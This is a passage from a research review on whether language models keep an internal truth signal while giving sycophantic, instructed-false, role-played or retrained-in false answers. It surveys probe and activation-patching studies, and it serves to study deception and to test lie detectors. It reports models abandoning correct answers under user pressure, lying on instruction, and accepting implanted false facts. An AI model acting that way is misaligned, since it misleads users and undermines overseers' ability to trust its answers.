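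The researchers then transplanted the output of one attention head at a time and found two groups. "Opinion heads", in the earlier layers, mattered only when the user gave an opinion, while "answer retrieval heads", from layer 17 on, mattered with or without one. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain version reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected cases to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion's effect was spread over more heads, and replacing the outputs of ten reduced sycophantic answers to 18.6% and 23.0%.

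Probes on these heads give the most direct evidence of what happens to the correct answer. When the user had stated an opinion, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. The retrieval heads strongly encoded the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer when it did. In the example, they apparently retrieved hydrogen, the user's answer, instead of helium.

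Chen and colleagues infer that the opinion heads carry a reference, something like "the option this user named", which the retrieval heads then look up in the prompt. The opinion heads do more than copy a letter, since eight of the ten strongest were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without naming it. They also don't seem to contain the answer itself. When the researchers moved an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the first user's answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head's output did.

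This is better evidence for non-formation than the logit lens alone could provide, because it comes from interventions and only includes cases where the model gave in. However, all three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the probes covered a small selection of heads at one position.

The restriction to one position matters because a hidden state can't draw on later tokens. If the opinion comes after the question and its options, as it did when the researchers repeated the experiment on the Llama model without instruction tuning, the hidden states at the question and options are the same with or without the opinion. Anything the model had computed about helium by then is still there, but the retrieval heads don't bring it to the last token, where the model produces its answer, so no verdict forms at that token. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, so in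 their experiment it could have changed every state that followed.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also challenge a correct answer without suggesting another. After a model answered a question correctly, Chen and colleagues had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to 38.6% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 10.7%. Gemma-2-9B changed too few answers for the researchers to analyse its attention heads.

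When the user objected without proposing an answer, the opinion heads had no option to refer to, and a largely different set of heads became important. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the heads specific to this kind of challenge strongly encoded the original correct answer after the user had objected. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which allows the model to give another.

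This resembles an override more than anything else in their experiments, since the correct answer is present and the model moves away from it. But in every case they analysed, the correct answer was also the answer the model had just given, so the heads might encode the previous answer rather than the truth, and push against it whether it was right or wrong. Genadi and colleagues posed a similar challenge to Gemma-3-4B, and their results make this plausible. The model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one on 21% of questions, and an incorrect answer with a correct one on another 11%. Probing the same heads after a wrong first answer would distinguish the two explanations, because heads that track the previous answer would then encode the wrong one.

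### Truth and giving in as separate directions

If a model abandons a correct answer because its internal signal of truth has weakened or reversed, the direction associated with abandoning the answer should be roughly opposite to the direction associated with truth. Genadi and colleagues compared the two directions in Gemma-3-4B. They took the sycophancy direction from probes that distinguished conversations where the model abandoned a correct answer from ones where it kept it, and the "truthful direction" from earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on making models answer more accurately.

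The two directions were only slightly opposed. The cosine of the angle between them averaged −0.22, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. About a third of the 32 most informative heads for one direction were also among the top 32 for the other.

Pushing the model's activations along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate both before and after the challenge, but the model still abandoned correct answers at the same rate. Pushing against the sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%. The reduction was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, from 51.7% to 25.0%, although pushing in random directions also lowered the rate there, to 42.7%.

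Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format and says that using identical templates for both tasks avoids the problem. But the templates in Pandey's appendix differ, since only one contains a user's opinion. A simpler explanation is that the two papers use "sycophancy direction" for different things. Pandey's direction separates cases where the user is wrong from cases where the user is right, so it ought to resemble a truth direction. The direction that Genadi and colleagues found separates cases where the model gives in to the user from cases where it keeps its answer, and this need not align with truth. A model could have one signal that the user is wrong and a separate tendency to yield. An override would need both, but finding that they are separate doesn't show that the first is active when the model yields.

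### "This is false" and "the answer is D"

The findings now look less contradictory than the researchers' summaries of them, because each experiment measured something different.

| Work | What it compared | What it could detect | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | wrong and right opinions | whether the user's claim is false | models distinguish the two, on average |
| Wang and colleagues | questions with and without a wrong opinion | which option the output scores favour | the correct option never gets a strong lead |
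| Chen and colleagues | the same, plus exchanged letters | which answer reaches the last token | the user's option arrives in place of the correct one |
| Genadi and colleagues | giving in and holding firm | whether the model will give in | mostly separate from truth |

Pandey's prompts ask the model whether a claim is correct. To answer, it needs some indication that the claim is false, but it doesn't need the right answer. A person can be sure that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia and still fail to think of Canberra. The multiple-choice prompts ask for a letter, which the model can produce without judging the user's choice. So a hidden state might contain the information that option B is false while nothing at the last token indicates option D. Both accounts would then be right, one about the model's judgment of the user's claim and the other about the correct answer.

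The findings would conflict only if they supported opposite claims about the same verdict on the same prompt, and the evidence doesn't yet allow that comparison. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that Pandey, Wang and Chen all examined internally. When Pandey ranked its heads by importance score, 21 of the top 32 for wrong users were also in the top 32 for false statements. When Pandey ranked the heads by the effect of transplanting their outputs, the two lists shared only 3 of their top 15, compared with 10 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B. The evidence for a shared error-detecting mechanism is therefore weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which also provides the most detailed evidence for non-formation.

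It is also unclear how well an ordinary truth probe works once a user has voiced an opinion. Pandey cites work by Ying and colleagues in which truth probes had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophancy in chat models. Pandey replies that such probes also pick up features specific to their training task, and reports an AUC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B for a probe trained on users' opinions and tested on isolated statements. The opposite test matters more for the comparison with a persisting intuition, because it would train a truth probe on statements that no user has endorsed and then test it on prompts where the model agrees with a falsehood.

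A model may also come to agree with a user in more than one way. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A language model that read only the replies could identify the type of agreement 57.8% of the time, but a probe on the hidden states identified it perfectly from layer 14 onward. Some difference in the hidden states was to be expected, since the instructions differed. When the researchers removed the instructions and relied on the described situation to create the pressure, a probe at layer 18 was still 96.7% accurate, though the situations also differed in their text. The results show that similar replies can follow quite different internal states. This also seems to be true when one user names a wrong answer and another only asks "Are you sure?", so a single account is unlikely to cover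 every case.

When the user names a wrong answer, current evidence suggests that the model does not form the correct answer internally, at least at the last token and in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether those models represent the user's answer as false.

### An experiment that could decide between them

An experiment needs to measure both verdicts in one model, on the same prompts, and only where the model gives in to the user. Llama-3.1-8B and the questions that Chen and colleagues selected would be a good start. Researchers would train two probes on prompts without an opinion, one to recognize whether a proposed answer is false and the other to identify the correct option, and fix the thresholds before testing. They would then apply both probes at every layer to prompts where the user is wrong and the model agrees. Prompts with correct opinions would serve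 as a control, because a probe could otherwise score well just by reacting to the presence of an opinion.

The probes would show what information is available, and a second step would test how the model uses it. The researchers would disable attention heads only in the layers after the correct verdict had appeared. They would not transplant anything from the plain version, because that would bring in the correct answer from outside.

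| Account | Correct option in the middle layers | "The user's answer is false" | After disabling late heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | leads, then loses | readable | the correct answer returns |
| Non-formation of both verdicts | never leads | not readable | the correct answer doesn't return |
| Non-formation of the answer only | never leads | readable | the model may drop the user's answer without finding the correct one |

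The two wrong options that the user didn't mention provide a further check. If the opinion only adds a fixed amount to the score of the user's option, the correct answer should stay as far ahead of those two as it was before. If the correct answer's score drops to their level, the opinion has disrupted the model's retrieval of the correct answer.

None of these measurements would show whether the model treats the opinion as evidence or goes along with it to win the user's approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a behavioural test that attributes the same wrong claim to different sources and varies whether the user will see the model's answer. Private answers could have separated two kinds of yielding in Asch's experiments in much the same way. If the model adopts a claim just as readily from a source other than the user, at least part of its agreement is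 a general response to what the prompt contains. If it agrees less when the user can't see the answer, the audience matters too. If hiding the answer makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the information about who is watching. Wang and colleagues found something similar when users claimed to be beginners or experts. The claims changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4% in any model, and in Llama-3.1-8B the hidden states for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped.

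## Whether the signal survives instructions to lie, role-play and retraining

A user's false opinion can change a language model's answer. Researchers have also changed answers by telling models to lie, drawing them into role-play and retraining them on false information. A probe can then test whether the internal truth signal still tracks the truth or changes with the stated answer.

### Lying on instruction

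In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used only easy statements, which a smaller model in the same family had already judged correctly with high confidence. The larger model was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts and less than 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would have made it right about half the time, so it must have used information about which statements were true to answer wrongly so consistently.

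Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of attention heads while the model answered honestly, then applied the same probes while it lied. Many probes from the early and middle layers still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell sharply, in some cases to 10%. Reversing the outputs of a probe with 10% accuracy would make it 90% accurate, so the information is still there. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23.

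Activation patching gave independent evidence about these layers. Replacing their attention outputs with those from an honest run raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Replacing the outputs of only 46 attention heads, less than 1% of the total, raised it to 83% on statements about science. The effect was weaker on other topics. On inventions, the same replacement raised the lying model's accuracy to only 40%, compared with 81% for the honest model.

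These transplants supply the correct answer from outside, so they don't show that the lying model had computed it. The probes in the earlier layers do suggest that it had, and together the two results are good evidence of an override. But the task almost guarantees an override, because to call true statements false every time, a model has to work out that they are true. A model can agree with a user who says Australia's capital is Sydney without working out that it is Canberra, so an override in instructed lying is little evidence of one in sycophantic agreement.

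### Negated statements and a termite problem

A truth probe can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with lying. Probes trained on plain statements sometimes do worse than chance on their negations, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They approximated the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t(G) + τ p t(P).

Here μ is the average hidden state for statements of the same type on the same topic. The number τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The directions t(G) and t(P) come from fitting the formula to real hidden states.

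Truth moves the hidden state along t(G) + t(P) for plain statements and along t(G) − t(P) for negated ones. A probe that learned only the first direction can separate true negations from false ones only to the extent that the two directions overlap. Their dot product is |t(G)|² − |t(P)|², so if t(G) and t(P) have the same length, the probe can't tell true negations from false ones. If t(P) is longer, the probe ranks false negations above true ones.

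Training on both kinds of statement can isolate t(G), which separated true from false statements in Llama-3-8B with an AUC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from this direction and tested it on lies that the model told in role-play. In one scenario, the model speaks for an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and assures the buyer that it knows of no bugs. They generated 208 replies and sorted them by hand into clear lies, clear truths and less certain cases. Although they had trained the classifier only on simple factual statements, it classified the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths with about 94% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 79%.

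In the estate agent example, the prompt mentions the termites, so the classifier could have detected that the reply contradicted the prompt without drawing on anything the model had learned in training. When a user states a false opinion, the prompt contains the false claim without the correct one, so the classifier's success with the estate agent is a poor guide to whether it would detect sycophancy.

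### Ordinary truth probes on sycophantic answers

The low scores that Pandey cites for truth probes on sycophantic answers come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

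For the sycophancy test, the researchers asked the model science questions, then repeated each one with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model changed its answer to match the user 8.5% of the time. The researchers paired each of these cases with one in which the same expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe couldn't tell the two cases apart by detecting agreement.

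The ordinary truth probes had an AUC of 0.62 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC was 0.74 in the versions of these models without post-training. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training separates sycophantic falsehoods from other kinds. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

When the researchers trained a single probe on every kind of example, including sycophantic answers, it performed well on all of them. So the model's hidden states do differ between sycophantic and sincere answers, but a probe trained on ordinary statements mostly misses the difference.

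This failure may be partly due to format. The training examples were mostly full sentences, whereas the sycophantic answers named the letter of an option, and a probe may not transfer easily between the two. The researchers also averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the answer, so the difference that the combined probe detects might arise only once the model has started to give the wrong answer. To override a correct verdict, the model would have to reach that verdict before it starts to answer.

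Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two probe directions, a and b, than the ordinary cosine:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √[(aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb)].

The matrix Σ records how the hidden states in the test set vary, so the measure gives little weight to directions in which they barely vary. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much less well (R² = 0.56). Even probes that transferred almost perfectly could have an ordinary cosine near zero. The slightly negative cosine (−0.22) that Genadi and colleagues found between their truth and sycophancy directions is therefore less informative than it seems. The transfer test is more direct evidence that the two directions are largely separate.

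### Pretending to be dishonest

In another test, Ying and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. A probe that tracks literal truth should then have an AUC near 0, and one that tracks what the user asked for should have an AUC near 1. The ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, so they didn't reliably track either.

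A probe trained on this dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It had learned from its labels to score falsehoods above truths, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of about 0.72. This suggests that part of the signal for literal truth is the same in both settings, although Ying and colleagues present the result as a failure to generalize.

They also cite work by Long and colleagues (2025) in which probes tracked the instructed answer rather than the truth. This may be compatible with the results on instructed lying in LLaMA-2, where the honest probes worked in the early and middle layers but reversed in later ones. Ying and colleagues took their main readings at layer 33, which is past the point of reversal in LLaMA-2, though the same layer may function differently in the two models.

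A direction that works across many kinds of truth may also have little influence on the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the model along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing it along the most general direction slightly weakened that preference. Neither had much effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, the case where a suppressed correct verdict would have been most interesting.

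### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks the internal truth signal through longer role-play. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers wrote yes-no questions and supplied both answers, so the model read "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" once with "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a logistic regression on the hidden states at the answer token to separate correct from incorrect answers. Because they supplied the answers, they could measure the signal even for an answer the model would never have given.

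The researchers began with a children's game in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before the game, the probe cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to new questions. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples, with incorrect answers scoring higher. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B.

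Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to recognize the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the correct one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the answers by whether they were factually correct. The prompt reverses the expected answer but not the facts, so a probe that relied on the expected answer would fail on half of these examples. To do better, the new probe had to rely on something the prompt didn't change.

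During the game, the model answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, compared with 99% before it. A probe could still separate correct from incorrect answers, which shows that the model's internal signal differed from its stated answers, although the probe needed labelled examples from the game to detect this.

The researchers summarize the probe's readings in a margin score:

margin score = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)].

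The sum runs over all questions q, and φ is the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability. Suppose the correct answers to two questions score 3 and 1, and the incorrect ones score −2 and 0. The margin score is 5 + 1 = 6. If the correct answers later score −1 and 0 and the incorrect ones score 2 and 1, the margin score becomes −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin score means the probe favours the incorrect answers overall. The margin score differs from the answer margin, which compares the model's own output scores.

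### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The probe that kept working during opposite day failed in ordinary conversation about a contentious topic. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

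For general questions, the margin score stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic under discussion, it became negative, so the probe favoured answers it had previously classed as false. The model's stated answers changed too:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
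| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

If the internal truth signal persisted like the Müller-Lyer illusion, it should have kept favouring the correct answers when the stated answers became wrong. It became wrong too, so it did not contradict the stated answers. The consciousness example is disputable because the researchers count "No" as the factual answer to whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences). They chose the chakras conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers, and the signal reversed there too.

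In both conversations, the signal was reversed in nearly every layer where the researchers could read it reliably, whereas in the instructed-lying experiment many probes on early layers still worked and those on later layers reversed. Gemma therefore showed no sign in these conversations of first favouring the correct answer and then overriding it. But the researchers took their readings after the model had already received an answer, so it could have favoured the correct one at an earlier token.

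Gemma hadn't written either of the original conversations. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as similar as possible, the signal reversed in much the same way. It also reversed when they measured it with an unsupervised method based on contrast-consistent search. After a long conversation, that method's accuracy often fell below chance even on general questions.

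### Arguments and stories

The signal could also change back quickly. In one script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin score rose and fell depending on which side the model was speaking for. In another test, the researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticizes them. The added exchange moved the signal partway back towards the correct answers but left the margin score below zero.

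Stories changed the signal much less than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the signal for related questions barely changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Reading false or fanciful claims is therefore not enough to reverse the signal.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, in which the hidden states adapt to the part the conversation gives the model and its underlying knowledge need not change. The argument between two copies is the best evidence for this, since it is hard to see why a model would gain and lose the same knowledge every time the speaker changed. Role-play also explains why the stories and the conversations had different effects, because a story places the false claims in a fictional world while the conversations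 attribute them to the model.

The probe may also have measured something other than truth from the start. Training it on opposite-day examples keeps it from relying on the answer a simple reversal rule requires, but it could still detect whether an answer fits what the current speaker would assert. For general facts, the speaker would nearly always assert the truth, even late in the chakras conversation. Either way, the result weakens the comparison with appearances that persist. A person can argue in a debate that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal and then that they aren't, and the same line will look longer throughout.

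The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion and nearly absent in the 4-billion, possibly because the smallest model is worse at using a long conversation. If the trend continued, the signal would be even less stable in larger models, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They studied few conversations because each needed its own set of questions, and asking a question might change the role the model is playing. They didn't establish what mechanism produces the reversals. Most importantly, they read the signal after supplying an answer, so they couldn't verify that the signal helps cause the model's answers.

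They did test a different direction, found at the token before the answer, which pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. For questions about consciousness, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation. A conversation can therefore change the effect of an intervention, but this result doesn't fill the gap in the main experiments.

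### Models trained to answer Alice and Bob differently

An instruction or a conversation affects a model only while it is in the prompt. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so it is a more severe test of whether the old signal survives. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. Bob's answer to an addition problem, for instance, is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They trained 96 of these quirky models, using 12 sets of questions and eight base models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

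They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe could continue to identify the correct answers, or it could follow the model's output and start to identify Bob's. To measure this, they calculated how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the truth with Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered about three quarters of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

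Probes worked best in the middle layers, and those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The signal therefore survived in a model that had learned to answer wrongly. But the training also rewarded correct answers for Alice, so computing them remained useful. Training that replaces the correct answer altogether would be a better test of persistence.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to replace facts in this way. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on these and the same number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model trained on it then used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

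The researchers applied standard truth probes to questions on which the implanted claim contradicted the real fact. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The internal truth signal had changed along with the stated answer, so after this kind of retraining, standard probes could usually find no conflict between the two.

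A more demanding test did find a difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained probes to separate false statements from true ones across many subjects, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

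The model may still register most of the implanted claims as false, but the documents suggest another explanation. They contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers found that one of the probes relied on features associated with how normal a text is and with hypothetical situations. That probe might have responded to the oddness of a claim even if the model kept no trace of the fact that the claim replaced.

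The standard probes also reversed when the researchers conveyed a falsehood through a persuasive prompt instead of retraining. The prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, whereas the retrained ones usually defended it. A reversed truth probe therefore doesn't show that a model will defend its answer when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the two approaches to get a single model to accept any new fact placed in a marked section of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each time stating the relevant fact in that section. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in 9% of replies, and the trained model did so in 86%.

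The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers. In the original model, these words surfaced much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the retrained model, a false fact in the marked section produced about the same reading as a true one.

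So on this measure, the reading from the original model marks a prompted falsehood as false, whereas the standard probes in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues classed prompted falsehoods as true. The two experiments used different models, prompts and instruments, and either result could be misleading. Sutradhar and Roger had the original model read replies written by the retrained model, which may have made the falsehood more conspicuous. They also fitted the lens on the original model, so it may be less accurate for the retrained one. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without citing the prompt. They warn that high scores on their main behavioural measure are harder to trust as a result, because the rewarded behaviour was close to what it measures.

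### Errors that outlast their correction

All these experiments tested whether a correct signal survives while the model gives wrong answers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the error survives. The equivalent in a language model would be an error that remains in its hidden states after retraining or further reasoning has corrected its answer.

The quirky models come closest. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's wrong answers, then tested them on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. These probes did not switch to following the model's output, so they could still detect something related to Bob's errors while the model gave the right answer.

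This is a weak parallel to the illusion. The model never rejected Bob's answers, since it had learned to give them whenever his name appeared. Many of his errors also follow from simple features of the question. In one dataset, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word on a list of positive words. A model could detect those words to judge the review correctly, without any tendency to give Bob's answer. None of the experiments described here trained a model to stop making an error and then looked for that error inside the model.

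Researchers could run such a test with one of the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Researchers could apply a truth probe while the model correctly rejects the law. If the probe still classed the law as true, the model's internal signal would be wrong and its answer right, as in the illusion, at least for that prompt.

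Retraining would allow a stricter test. Researchers would choose a misconception that a model consistently repeats, fix a probe and its threshold, and then train the model on documents that correct the mistake. They would also need a similar model that had never made the mistake, for comparison. Any model trained on a lot of text may encode the fact that a myth is popular, so finding the myth in the corrected model would be little evidence that the misconception survived if the probe found it just as easily in the comparison model. The experiment should also include current flagship models if their developers allow access, because every model in the experiments above has open weights and at most 70 billion parameters.

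## Whether the signal is a belief, a seeming or bare information

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains enough information to tell which answer is correct, but not that the model takes that answer to be true. An atlas contains the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it has no beliefs and nothing seems true to it.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate the difference between information and belief with a forecaster and his uncle. The uncle is always wrong about share prices, so the forecaster gets them right by reversing whatever the uncle tells him. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may extract an accurate verdict that the language model never uses.

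Some critics think language models can't have beliefs, since training only teaches them to predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true might help a model make those predictions. Experiments are then needed to find out whether any model does this.

### Probes that detected negation

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two early kinds of truth probe using LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model. The first kind followed Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses labelled statements. Probes trained on six other subjects correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts. The researchers then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

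The researchers made the task much easier by training new probes on the original scientific facts, in plain form, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly. Bürger and colleagues later found a direction that works for both plain and negated statements, so the failure shows only that these probes had not isolated truth.

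The second method was contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues designed to work without truth labels. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of statements and their negations. The probes satisfied the training objective almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The last-layer probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Its average score was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each were true.

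More varied training data would remove that particular shortcut, but the training objective allows many others. For any property P that a sentence x might have,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe that detects sentences that are both true and commonly believed is as consistent as one that detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Farquhar and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument. Labelled data has the same weakness, because researchers can only label settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely accepted and easy to look up.

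In the Sydney case, a probe that detects what most reference works say would also classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. If the model then agrees with the user, its answer conflicts with information about what people write, and the model may have that information without believing what they write.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These are matters of degree, and the more fully a representation satisfies them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

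Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. This requirement applies to settled facts, not to claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". In the LLaMA experiments, the labelled probe passed on plain scientific facts and the unlabelled one failed. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people can have false beliefs, because they want a model's beliefs to help explain why it performs well. They also draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that an interpreter has to assume that a stranger's beliefs are mostly true to make sense of them.

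A coherent representation classifies related sentences consistently. It should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and a statement and its negation in opposite ways. The direction Bürger and colleagues found does well on negation, where the early probes failed badly. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the representation to cover combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

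A signal is uniform if the same method of reading it works across subjects. It would not be uniform if truth lay along one direction for statements about cities and the opposite direction for statements about numbers. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained met this requirement on ordinary statements but did poorly on sycophantic answers. So the signal may be least uniform in the cases where researchers most want to know what the model believes.

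The last criterion, use, requires the representation to help determine the output in the way a belief would. In one imagined test, a model recommends an umbrella on a rainy day, and researchers shift its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation. The forecaster's predictions fail this test, since changing them would not affect what the uncle buys. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting activations along the most general truth direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, which also counts against use.

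Failing the test on sycophantic prompts would not settle whether the signal is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two behave differently. A model that agreed with every user would give the same answer whatever it believed, so researchers would need another task in which the belief could affect the answer.

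Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. They report strong accuracy in large models and moderate coherence. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, and pushing the model along the probes' directions reliably changed its behaviour. The results were most encouraging for single heads. They conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which holds roughly that a state is a belief if it performs the basic functions of a belief.

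This is the most favourable evidence for belief, but two of the results are also compatible with something weaker. A push can change the model's behaviour in a different way from a change of belief. And a probe trained on many subjects will find a direction that works for all of them if one exists, even if the model uses different directions for different subjects.

All four criteria also describe a model at a single time, so they don't test whether a signal persists after a change. A signal could meet all four and still vanish as soon as a user objected. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some of a model's beliefs should perhaps stay stable as it reads new information, but they leave open whether to require this.

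### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most truth probes depend on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so whatever is not true must be false. The second is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would not have learned whether it is true or false. The third is that the signal is carried by the last token, which in "Boston is in the US." is the full stop.

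They propose three categories instead. Let φ be a statement, K what the model learned in training, and ζ and ξ two thresholds:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested probes on them in 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary two-way probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false, even when the probes could abstain. A new probe, which reads every token and has separate outputs for true, false and neither, did much better and transferred better to other subjects.

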